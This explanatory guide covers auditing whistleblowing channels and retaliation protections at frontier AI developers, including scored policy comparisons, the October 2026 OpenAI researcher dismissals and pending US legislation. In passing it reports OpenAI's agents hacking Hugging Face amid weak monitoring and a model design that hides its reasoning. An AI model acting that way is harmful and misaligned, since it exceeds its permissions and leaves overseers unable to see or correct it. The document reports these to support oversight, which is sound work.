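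Anthropic's public policy is narrower. According to AIWI, the first version covered only suspected non-compliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Anthropic said that other policies, then unpublished, dealt with everything else. The researcher could use this channel only if she could name a commitment that her colleagues had failed to meet. Its scope therefore shrinks whenever the company loosens the Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic turned many of its stricter standards into recommendations for the whole industry in February 2026, staff presumably could no longer report a failure to meet them as non-compliance. Anthropic updated the reporting policy that month, and told the Future of Life Institute that staff can now ask informally whether something might be a violation. That helps people who are unsure, provided that someone records their questions.

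Scope also includes who may report. OpenAI's policy applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. It mentions former employees only in its appendix for the European Union, and OpenAI left them out when the 2026 survey asked whom its policy protects. People who resign over safety are among the most likely to have something to report, so an auditor should find out what happened the last time one of them tried to report.

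A footnote in OpenAI's policy asks contractors to go to their own employer first, unless the concern involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. A contractor who rates a model's answers might notice that it has begun giving useful advice on poisons. The footnote is in the section on misconduct, so she can't easily tell whether it applies to her concern. If she does go to her agency, it can't judge the danger and may not want to annoy a large client. The auditor could ask the agency how many such concerns it has received and how many it has passed on to OpenAI.

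### Intake and anonymity

Many warnings start as ordinary conversation. OpenAI's policy recommends this for AI safety concerns, saying staff can often discuss them best in the normal course of research and launches. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, a journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes that they usually raise a concern informally, more than once, before they try an official channel. Journalists mostly meet people whose employers did not listen, so this may not be typical. Informal warnings still matter to an auditor because the official file may begin weeks after the first one.

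For each case in the sample, the auditor can search the team's chat and meeting notes for earlier versions of the concern. OpenAI expects managers to escalate issues promptly, so she can also ask a dozen managers about the last safety concern they passed on. If none can name one, either few concerns came up in the past year or managers are not passing them on.

Anonymous reports usually come through a hotline. OpenAI has its Integrity Line, and Anthropic uses a service from NAVEX, which sells reporting software. Where an outside vendor keeps the log, the auditor should get it from the vendor and match every entry to a case in the company's files to find any reports that were dropped.

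The content of an anonymous report can identify its author even if the software doesn't. OpenAI says that it can't use metadata to identify an anonymous reporter, and that it can send her questions through the line without learning who she is. But if only five people saw the hacking results, a report about them would narrow the search to those five. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters. The main text of the 2026 policy promises to respect anonymity but does not repeat the ban. The auditor should read several anonymous reports as the team concerned received them, and judge whether a colleague could guess who wrote them. She should also check who opened each file.

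Staff who give their names need protection as well. AIWI points out that OpenAI's promise to get a whistleblower's consent before sharing her identity appears only in the EU appendix, so a researcher in San Francisco can't tell whether the promise covers her.

Some people with concerns never report them. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page that urges developers to publish their policies, repeats one former insider's claim that managers at a company it does not name automatically learned who had taken whistleblowing training. An auditor can check for the same problem by asking who receives the attendance list.

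### Triage when nobody has broken a rule

At OpenAI, triage, the sorting of new reports, determines which of two procedures applies. OpenAI investigates a report of misconduct if it contains a credible allegation. It reviews AI safety concerns under a separate procedure, and its policy says such a review is "not considered a formal investigation".

The Compliance team and subject matter experts review whether the right people are making, or have made, the decision with enough information. They may conclude that it is a business or policy decision and that the appropriate people took part. Otherwise, they can escalate it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

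This is an improvement on OpenAI's 2024 policy, which sent concerns about business choices, including launches, to the teams responsible for them. Under that policy, our researcher's report would probably have gone back to the people whose tests she doubted. Under the 2026 policy, someone outside the team at least asks whether the decision-makers knew of her objection.

There is a reasonable case for limiting the review to whether the decision-makers saw the objection. A compliance officer can answer that question, and if Compliance could overturn technical decisions, anyone who lost an argument could start it again. But people can be fully informed and still make a dangerous decision. If the executives read the researcher's memo and launched the model anyway, Compliance could close her case without anyone finding out whether she was right.

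The auditor should therefore accept "appropriate stakeholder involvement" as a result only with evidence, such as the names of the people who decided, the document that told them about the concern, and the date they received it. If that document reduced the researcher's three pages to one reassuring line, the people who decided did not have enough information, and the review did not meet its own standard.

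It can be hard to tell which of the two procedures a report belongs in. OpenAI counts an intentional violation of its AI policies as misconduct, but it lists non-compliance with the Preparedness Framework, its safety framework, as an example of an AI safety concern. The difference seems to be intent, which nobody can establish before looking into the matter. If the handler assumes that a skipped test was an honest mistake, the report goes to the review and no investigator looks for evidence that it was deliberate. An auditor can list every reported breach of the framework, note which procedure each one went through, and ask what the handler knew about intent when choosing it. She should also look for cases that moved from a review to an investigation when new facts emerged. If there have been none in several years, handlers' first guesses about intent have probably determined which procedure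 each report went through.

OpenAI warns that it might not be able to investigate a report that is too vague, which is fair. But handlers can send questions through the Integrity Line, so the auditor should check whether they asked any before closing a case as too vague.

Speed matters more for a safety concern than for most complaints, because a release may be days away. The policy does not require a release to wait for a review to finish. For each safety concern, the auditor should compare the dates of the report, the end of the review, and the model's release, because a review that ends after the release can at best lead to a withdrawal.

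### Finding someone who can judge the evidence

A fraud investigator can follow invoices without being an expert accountant. But to judge whether colleagues stopped testing a model too early, an investigator needs help from someone who knows how to draw out a model's hacking skills. Only a few people at a company may be able to do this, and many of them work on the team under investigation or hope to join it.

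Companies can put specialists inside the whistleblowing function, borrow them from elsewhere in the company, or hire outsiders. In the November 2025 survey, Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it did all three. OpenAI's answers, which it repeated in 2026, are harder to reconcile. It said its whistleblowing function could engage external expertise without approval, but when asked how the function gets technical expertise, it selected only consulting internal experts and not a budget to hire outside AI experts. AIWI also found it unclear whether the subject matter experts in OpenAI's safety reviews are internal or external. An auditor could settle this by asking for the last contract with an outside expert.

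For each technical case, the auditor should find out who advised the handler, whose team they belonged to, and whether they stood to gain from the launch. The advice should be in writing, next to the question that prompted it, because a handler who asked "Is this a normal testing procedure?" may have received an honest yes that did not address the researcher's concern.

The best way to settle such a dispute is often to run the test again. An engineer from another team could take the same model, spend the extra days on it and report the score. The auditor should check whether anyone tried this, and whether the investigator had the authority to demand computing time and access to the model. If a new test would take months or the experts still disagree, the handler should record both views in the file and pass the decision to someone accountable for it, since handlers are not appointed to make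 safety decisions.

Consulting an expert also makes anonymity harder to protect, because the more detail the expert receives, the easier it is to work out who wrote the report. An outside expert is less likely to recognise the author but has to see confidential material. AIWI's Third Opinion service lets insiders ask independent experts anonymous questions without revealing company secrets. This could help the researcher decide whether to report at all, though an expert who hasn't seen the results can only answer in general terms.

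The investigator's position in the company matters as well as her skill. Critics of OpenAI's 2024 policy, including Transformer, objected that its channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The 2026 policy gives Compliance the central role instead. AIWI considers this a partial remedy because the policy does not explain how independent Compliance is of Legal, Human Resources and the executives.

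Meta's planned procedure could send a report to an executive with a stake in the outcome. Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it is developing a procedure for reports about its safety framework and catastrophic risk, and that all reports will ultimately go to its internal governance function, its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk. If a report concerns a launch that the Chief AI Officer wanted, an auditor would need to check who receives it instead. OpenAI promises to confirm that no conflict of interest exists before it assigns a misconduct report, and the auditor can ask for the record of that check in each case.

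### Investigation, feedback and appeal

In a misconduct case at OpenAI, the investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. She then discusses her findings with colleagues such as HR and reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". A manager has to be involved if someone is to face discipline, but findings can also be weakened at this stage. The auditor should therefore compare the investigator's first written conclusion with the final one, ask who requested each change, and check whether that manager supervises the person under investigation.

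An auditor may not get to see the case files. AIWI notes that the policy doesn't rule out the company claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, over discussions of reports and investigations. The auditor should settle her access to the files before she begins. If the company withholds any, she should state how many, since an opinion on thirty cases means less if the company chose which thirty she could read.

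Safety reviews may leave fewer records because nobody conducts an investigation. At a minimum, the file should contain the original report, the question Compliance asked its experts, their answers, and evidence that decision-makers had the facts. Without these, an auditor can confirm that a review ended but can't tell whether it was fair.

Feedback is the easiest stage to test because messages are dated. OpenAI's 2024 policy said that reporters who gave their names "may be provided with feedback", case by case. Its 2026 policy aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, absent extenuating circumstances, to provide an update within 30 days, but these commitments appear under the heading of misconduct. The part on AI safety concerns sets no deadline and says only that Compliance will follow up and tell the reporter when the review has concluded. OpenAI could therefore leave a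 safety researcher waiting for months without breaching the policy, although California's SB 53 would still entitle some staff to monthly updates.

The auditor should calculate the delays separately for the two kinds of report, and read the messages as well as count them. A useful reply tells the researcher whether anyone ran the extra tests and what the company decided. If the message only thanks her and confirms that the review has ended, it meets a deadline, but she can't tell whether to take the matter further.

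An appeal matters most in technical cases, where the first answer may depend on which expert the handler happened to call. Whoever hears the appeal should have had no part in the first decision and should be able to consult a different expert. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Google DeepMind 5 out of 10 for a formal right of appeal and the other eight companies zero. OpenAI warns in its policy that it may not resolve every concern to the employee's complete satisfaction, and it offers no next step inside the company, though the employee can still go to a regulator. Where a company has no appeal, the auditor can look for people who reported the same concern twice by different routes and check whether the second handler knew about the first report.

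### Escalation, closure and the file

OpenAI "may" notify the board's Audit Committee of misconduct, depending on how serious the allegations are, and Compliance may escalate a safety concern to the Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate". Neither rule specifies when a handler must escalate a case, so the auditor should read the files, pick the five most serious cases herself, and check whether the directors heard about them, how soon, and whose account they received. At Anthropic, she can start from the quarterly updates the company has promised its board.

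A complaint about a senior executive needs a route that avoids that executive and anyone who works for them. Outside reviewers disagree about whether OpenAI has one. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI 10 out of 10 for a separate channel, while AIWI found no separate process in the policy for escalating misconduct by senior leaders. The company told the Institute that whistleblowers can report to a board member or committee, but the policy's list of places to report misconduct does not include the board. Both reviewers could be right if the route exists and the policy doesn't mention it. In that case, staff may not know about it, so the auditor should ask for the contact details and find out where employees would have seen them.

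Companies often close a case when someone promises to fix the problem. Suppose the review agreed with our researcher and the evaluation team promised to test future models for longer. The auditor should check the next model's test records to see whether the team did this. She should also check what happened to the model that prompted the complaint, since testing future models for longer won't fix a dangerous model that customers already use.

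An auditor can trace a report through to its closed case only if the company keeps records. The Institute's list includes a policy on how long the company keeps reports, typically five to seven years, and secure storage with a trail of who did what. In 2026 all nine companies scored zero on both. They may simply have disclosed nothing, because a large company would need some kind of case system to run a hotline. The auditor can find out by picking a two-year-old entry from the hotline's log and asking for its file. A company may have good reasons to delete the reporter's name after a while, but it can keep the substance of the concern and a record of its response.

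### How outsiders have graded the policies

AIWI has examined OpenAI's channel most closely. It compared the 2024 policy with Transparency International's principles and the EU Directive, and had specialists, including the convenor of the group that developed ISO 37002, review the analysis. It identified seven priority problems, among them the legal team's control of reports, the lack of a commitment to keep whistleblowers informed, and confusion about what would trigger an independent investigation. AIWI then shared its recommendations with OpenAI.

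AIWI found that OpenAI's new policy significantly or partly addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it called critical. Those three were the stronger role for Compliance, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and the deadlines. OpenAI told AIWI that it was already revising the policy when the findings arrived, so AIWI can't take credit for all the changes. AIWI called the new policy the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier AI company.

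The remaining gaps concern independence, appeals, confidentiality outside the EU, the lack of any published measure of how well the system works, and whether staff could enforce the company's promises in court. This preliminary assessment was based on the document alone.

AIWI's wider campaign, which has more than 35 signatories, asks companies to publish their policies so that outsiders can do this kind of analysis. The campaign page sorts companies into three levels. A Level 0 company discloses little more than the existence of a policy. A Level 1 company publishes the full policy, with procedures and deadlines. A Level 2 company also publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as outcomes, retaliation complaints and reporter satisfaction. The page lists only OpenAI at Level 1 and no company at Level 2, though it does not reflect Anthropic's narrower policy.

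AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that one AI company, which he declined to name, had sent a cease-and-desist letter in response to the campaign. The Information also reported the letter.

The Future of Life Institute covers more companies in less depth. It sorts its 29 items into five groups: reporting channels, protections, investigation, oversight of the system, and AI-specific provisions. Its reviewers use public documents and the company's survey answers to score each item from 0 to 10, giving zero where they find no information. The overall score appears to be the average of the five group averages. The first set of scores below comes from the institute's November 2025 table and the second from its July 2026 index.

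| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 | Main evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy on its safety framework |
| Google DeepMind | 4.9 | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | Code of ethics |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.5 | Short public statement |
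| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | None found |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | None found |

In November 2025, every company scored zero for measuring its system's effectiveness and for regular outside audit and certification. Both scores were still zero for all nine companies in 2026. Meta earned the only points for oversight of the system that year, scoring 10 for training.

### What a policy score leaves out

Some of the change in these scores reflects what companies disclosed. Meta's score more than doubled between the two editions. It answered the survey in 2026 but not in 2025, so the Institute may have learned about arrangements that already existed. Google DeepMind outscores OpenAI mainly because of its survey answers, whereas OpenAI has published its policy for anyone to check.

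The Future of Life Institute's treatment of those answers also varies. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that reporters can go to regulators if it misses a deadline. It reported no changes in 2026. The Institute still gave it zero for acknowledgement and 2 for feedback in both years. The reviewers may have doubted the claim, but they accepted other survey answers that outsiders could not verify either.

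At least one score looks wrong. In 2026 OpenAI received zero for anonymous two-way reporting, down from 10, although its policy describes a hotline that lets Compliance exchange messages with an anonymous reporter. Restoring the 10 would raise OpenAI's average from 5.4 to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind. The order of the top three companies is therefore not very reliable, but one mistaken score could not explain the gap between them and xAI.

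The average also doesn't show what kind of weakness a company has. A missing appeal lowers the score as much as a missing acknowledgement, though a researcher with a disputed technical claim would probably need the appeal more. A company can also score well on its written policy and still be hostile to critics. In its report, the Institute calls Meta's policy scores reasonable but says the company undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids someone to criticise the company.

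A whistleblowing system can also rate differently when compared with those in other industries. AIWI cites a study of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's system among the bottom three. This doesn't necessarily contradict the Institute's ranking, since Google could be near the top of nine AI developers and near the bottom of a stronger group. An auditor who reported only the Institute's ranking would make a board too confident in the system.

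A policy score covers whether a procedure exists and part of its design. It shows almost nothing about whether the procedure works in practice, because the reviewers don't examine case files. For an auditor, the scores are most useful as a list of documents to request. Where the Institute found no appeal process, retention policy or performance measures, the auditor can ask the company for each one and for the most recent case in which it was used.

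## Checking that people who report are protected

A company can handle a report correctly and later punish the person who made it. Suppose the researcher who doubted the hacking tests receives a prompt acknowledgement, a fair review and a full reply. Six months later, her manager moves her to a minor project and her annual share grant is half its usual size. Neither event would appear in the case file, because the company had already closed it. To look for retaliation, an auditor has to examine contracts, pay and dismissals as well as the whistleblowing records.

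### Terms that could silence staff

The auditor starts with contracts, because a clause can deter people from reporting at all. She needs every template the company used during the year and a sample of signed copies, since some people negotiate their own terms when they leave.

| Document | Wording to look for | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Employment contract | A definition of confidential information so broad that it includes safety problems | Does it clearly allow staff to go to a regulator without permission? |
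| Severance agreement | A promise not to criticise the company, or to keep the agreement itself secret | How many people signed, and what would they have lost by refusing? |
| Equity plan | A power to cancel shares that people have already earned, or to exclude them from share sales | Has the company ever used or threatened to use it? |
| Arbitration clause | A duty to settle disputes in private | Does it cover retaliation claims? |
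| Investigation notice | A ban on discussing an inquiry with anyone | Does it exempt lawyers and regulators? |
| Device and messaging rules | A right to search personal phones, or a list of approved apps | When did staff last receive the rules? |

OpenAI's exit paperwork combined several of these terms. In May 2024, journalists revealed that the company was pressing departing employees to sign very broad non-disparagement and non-disclosure provisions or lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the provisions would have barred signatories from criticising OpenAI indefinitely, even if they relied only on public facts. Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch,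 2026).

OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the provisions. An auditor would check whether that promise reached everyone affected, because a former employee who missed the news might still be obeying the provisions. She would list the people who left while the terms were in use, look for a written release to each of them, and check whether the current equity plan still lets the company cancel shares. Bullock and Arnold also point out that the promise did not change the law, so another developer could propose similar terms.

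In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms for criticism about risk, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and independent experts, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed. Companies have most reason to resist this last request, because it would let an employee decide when the other routes had failed.

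Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for calling their employer reckless without offering many details. They may have had few details to give, or the agreements they were complaining about may have kept them from giving more. An outsider can't tell which, but an auditor with access to the company could ask the signatories privately.

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had taken the matter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made staff give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 forbids impeding anyone from contacting the agency about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality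 agreement. The SEC doesn't have to prove that a clause silenced anybody. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over severance agreements that made departing staff waive their right to such rewards. No public action against OpenAI appears to have followed, but the SEC rarely confirms its investigations, so this doesn't clear the company.

Meta has gone further and enforced a non-disparagement clause. In March 2025, an emergency arbitrator ordered Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, to stop promoting *Careless People*, her critical memoir of the company, under her 2017 severance agreement. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Her book is mostly about Facebook rather than AI, but an engineer deciding whether to speak out after leaving Meta's AI division would probably have heard of the ruling. The auditor should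 therefore ask the company to list every time it has enforced such a clause or threatened to, including in lawyers' letters that never led to a case.

### What happened to reporters afterwards

The auditor matches each person who reported with several colleagues of the same level, team and length of service whose ratings were similar before the report. She then compares the two groups' ratings, bonuses, share grants, promotions and departures over the next year. At an AI company she should also compare access to computing time and unreleased models, because a researcher who loses these can hardly do her job even if her salary stays the same.

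The comparison can itself expose people who reported. If the auditor asks human resources for the pay records of nine named employees, someone there may guess why. Requesting the records of whole departments and doing the matching herself is safer. She can't include anonymous reporters in the comparison without identifying them, but she can have the hotline's vendor ask them how colleagues have treated them since they reported.

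Frontier developers probably receive too few serious safety reports for departure rates to show much about whether reporters are protected. Suppose twelve named people raised concerns last year and three of them have left, while a tenth of similar colleagues left in the same period. The reporters left at two and a half times the usual rate, but if reporting made no difference, three or more of the twelve would still leave about 11% of the time. Pooling several years of reports would help, although managers and policies change in that time.

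Even in a larger sample, reporters may differ from their colleagues in ways the records don't capture. Someone who has lost faith in her employer is more likely to report a danger and also more likely to resign, which can make retaliation look more common than it is. Matching reporters with colleagues who have similar performance ratings can hide part of the retaliation, because a manager may have marked a critic down for raising the problem in meetings during the months before her formal report. The auditor should therefore date the start of each case from the first informal warning.

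With so few cases, she reads each one. For every dismissal, demotion or resignation within a year of a report, she asks what reasons the company wrote down at the time and who proposed the step. She also checks whether that person knew about the report. A manager who didn't know can't have been retaliating, although someone who did know may have prompted the decision.

A reporter's treatment can change long after her case closes, so the company should check in with her at intervals, for example after three, six and twelve months, and continue through at least one pay review and one round of share grants. The auditor can check whether the company did this and how it acted on the answers. The auditor should also call a few reporters, including some who have left, and ask how the company treated them and any colleagues who supported them as witnesses, because a company can punish witnesses too.

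### When there is more than one motive

Employers rarely record a complaint as the reason for a dismissal. They usually give another reason, which may be true. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. In the weeks before, she had opposed a risky product launch and warned about child safety. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, concede that almost no one can prove the dismissal was retaliation.

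An auditor can borrow a test that American courts use in retaliation cases. Under several federal statutes and California's general whistleblower law, the employee has to show that her report was a contributing factor in the decision against her, meaning it played some part. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. The auditor's most useful evidence on this second point is how the company treated people who did the same thing but had reported nothing. If an engineer was warned for emailing a confidential file to his own account, and a colleague who had reported a concern was fired for doing the same, the company has to explain the difference.

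Safety staff have a further problem, because raising concerns is part of their job. US federal employees in that position have faced a harder test of "actual retaliation", according to a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases, and Senator Chuck Grassley has proposed a bill to return them to the contributing-factor test. An AI company's policy could create a similar gap if it treats a safety researcher's memo as ordinary work and only a hotline call as a report. The people most likely to notice danger would then have the least protection. The auditor should count a memo as a report whenever it told someone with the power to act that there was a danger.

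### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on AI safety. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September, The Information, a technology news site, claimed that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some had turned on disappearing messages in Signal, an encrypted messaging app, for chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety non-profit Redwood Research. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

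OpenAI defends the firings on grounds of confidentiality. In a statement reproduced by Financial Express, its research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They described a significant breach of trust beyond what the researchers had acknowledged, and said the decisions were not about safety concerns. OpenAI told NPR, in a story KJZZ published as *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that each researcher had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their contacts with an outside evaluator. It told the Journal that it had not approved Signal, but that using the app was not the only reason for the firings. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, since a rival could learn a great deal from the design of an unreleased model.

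All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. They also deny being the source of the article, as does Greenblatt. Each describes a different set of facts:

- **Korbak** was the technical contact for METR and Redwood, the outside groups that investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face. He had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. He says OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, and gave him no details and nothing in writing.
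- **Balesni** had argued inside OpenAI for an industry agreement to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that he had permission to speak to Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing his proposal. According to him, OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.
- **Wang** says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had received access for recruiting work and says she had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. She opened a sensitive message by mistake, by her account, and told the executive immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself.

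Critics, including Koch and two co-authors in the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), have noted that the dismissals came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House Accord, which promises outside auditors. This is weak evidence of motive because the leak inquiry had begun before the signing. The researchers' criticisms and The Information's article both came shortly before the inquiry, so the sequence of events fits either side's account.

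*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive about the dispute on 29 October. They asked what the three researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November. By early December, it seems that OpenAI had not replied publicly and the researchers had not sued. The lawmakers also wrote that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. An auditor would want to know how those two have fared since.

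### Telling punishment from enforcement of confidentiality

OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, which is reasonable but leaves outsiders with two incompatible accounts. An auditor with access to the files would need to resolve the conflict between them.

| Question | Evidence | Supports the company | Supports the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which rule did each person break? | Policy text in force at the time, training records | A clear rule that staff knew about | A rule that managers wrote or tightened afterwards |
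| What sensitive information did each person mishandle? | Documents, messages, access logs | A particular secret reached someone without clearance | Nobody can identify one |
| Who had approved the contact? | Emails giving permission, the description of Korbak's role | The researcher went beyond the permission | He stayed within it |
| How did others fare? | Files on past breaches and on everyone in this inquiry | The same penalty for people who had raised no concerns | Milder treatment for them |
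| Who decided, and when? | Drafts and messages between the people who decided | Findings came first, and the decision-makers had no stake | An executive whose plans the researchers opposed pressed for dismissal |

The answers could differ for each of the three. Wang's case may be the easiest to check, because her requests to have the access removed should have left tickets in the IT department's system, and the mail server should show how often she opened the inbox. If the records match her account and OpenAI still says the access was no problem, the auditor should ask which other rule OpenAI believes she broke.

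Korbak's case depends more on what his job allowed. He had to work with outside investigators on an unprecedented incident, and the researchers wrote in their open letter that the company was developing its internal policies in real time. He told the Journal that he used both Signal and the company's Slack to talk to Greenblatt, whom METR had contracted for the investigation. If OpenAI never told him which channel to use, a finding of "unsanctioned channels" is weak evidence that he was dishonest. If it told him to keep everything on Slack, its position is much stronger. A company could avoid this problem by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators and how, as Korbak now recommends.

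The missing messages make it hard to establish whether the researchers leaked anything. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But once the messages are gone, the company can't use them to prove a leak, and the researchers can't use them to prove their innocence. The auditor should record whether a leak occurred as unknown and find out how many colleagues used the same setting. If half the company used it, it would be a poor reason to dismiss three people.

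She should also examine the leak inquiry. Searching personal phones can reveal who has been talking to a lawyer, a regulator or a journalist, so an investigator looking for a leaker may accidentally identify a whistleblower. She should ask who authorised the searches, what staff thought would happen if they refused, and how investigators handled messages unrelated to the leak. If the company has no written limits on such searches, it should adopt some, whatever the outcome of these three cases.

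The auditor can compare this case with OpenAI's earlier dismissal of another safety researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reports that he said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI #8*, a blog commentary by thezvi, summarises his claim that human resources had given him an official warning for sending the board a memo about weak security. Two episodes are too few to establish a pattern, so the auditor should look for people who shared documents with outsiders during the same years and had never criticised the company.

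The three dismissals may have made OpenAI staff more afraid to report, even if OpenAI could justify them all. Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. Both have an interest in saying so, but an auditor who arrives soon after such dismissals should expect staff to be guarded in interviews.

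### Gaps in American law

Most American employees work "at will", which means that their employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason that isn't illegal, and usually doesn't have to put the reason in writing. So the researchers' complaint that they received no written explanation doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law. An auditor could still criticise the lack of a written explanation, because a dismissal is easier to check when the company wrote down its reasons beforehand.

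An employee who thinks she was dismissed in retaliation has to find a law that protects what she did, and much depends on whom she told. The federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect staff of listed companies, but only if they disclose securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. The Dodd-Frank Act has stronger remedies for people who report securities violations. However, the Supreme Court held in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that it protects only those who have reported to the SEC, so an employee who reports internally first can lose access to those remedies.

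California's general whistleblower law covers internal reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also protects "covered employees" who report catastrophic dangers, but only if they tell a state or federal authority or certain people inside the company, which excludes METR and Redwood. If the three researchers sued under SB 53, they would probably have to argue that OpenAI punished them for what they told colleagues and directors. They would also have to show that warnings about future model designs described a specific danger.

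Bullock and Arnold give a hypothetical example of the remaining gap. A company's tests show that its new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that staff consider easy to get around, then releases the model with a misleading account of the tests. An employee confidentially reports this to a government agency. When Bullock and Arnold wrote in 2025, it was doubtful that she would have had legal recourse if she were fired, because it wasn't clear that the company had broken a law. In California, SB 53's ban on materially misleading statements would now strengthen her position, but an employee in a state without such a law could still have no protection.

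### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would close much of this gap. Senator Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, and Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. The legislation would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law related to AI or security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology. It would also protect them if they report a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company broke no law.

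The bill would let workers report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or certain supervisors, and they would need only a reasonable belief that the problem was real. It uses the same rules of proof as the statute that protects airline workers, including the contributing-factor test. A worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to federal court. According to Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, the remedies include getting her job back and twice her lost wages. Companies could not use contracts or forced arbitration to take these rights away, so exit agreements like OpenAI's could not block protected reports. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill allows six years to file a claim and offers whistleblowers no rewards.

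The bill does not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups, and it probably does not protect reports of highly speculative harms. Bullock and Arnold think these limits are sensible because a broader law could let a disgruntled employee hand secrets to a competitor. AIWI supports the bill but wants it to protect more people. Under the current bill, Balesni might have had a claim over what he told a board member and a senior executive about unreadable models, if a court accepted that the danger was specific enough. His conversations with Greenblatt would not have been protected.

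In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500. If it doesn't pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and three of the six senators who introduced the bill are Democrats, so a new version seems likely. In the meantime, employees who report a danger have to rely on existing laws.

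## What the number of reports can show

Directors usually see a page of figures about the whistleblowing channel rather than the files themselves, and an auditor often receives the same page before she opens a case. She can learn from it whether staff use the channel and which files to read first, but not how much danger staff have noticed, because the figures leave out concerns that nobody reported.

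### Six measures and their benchmarks

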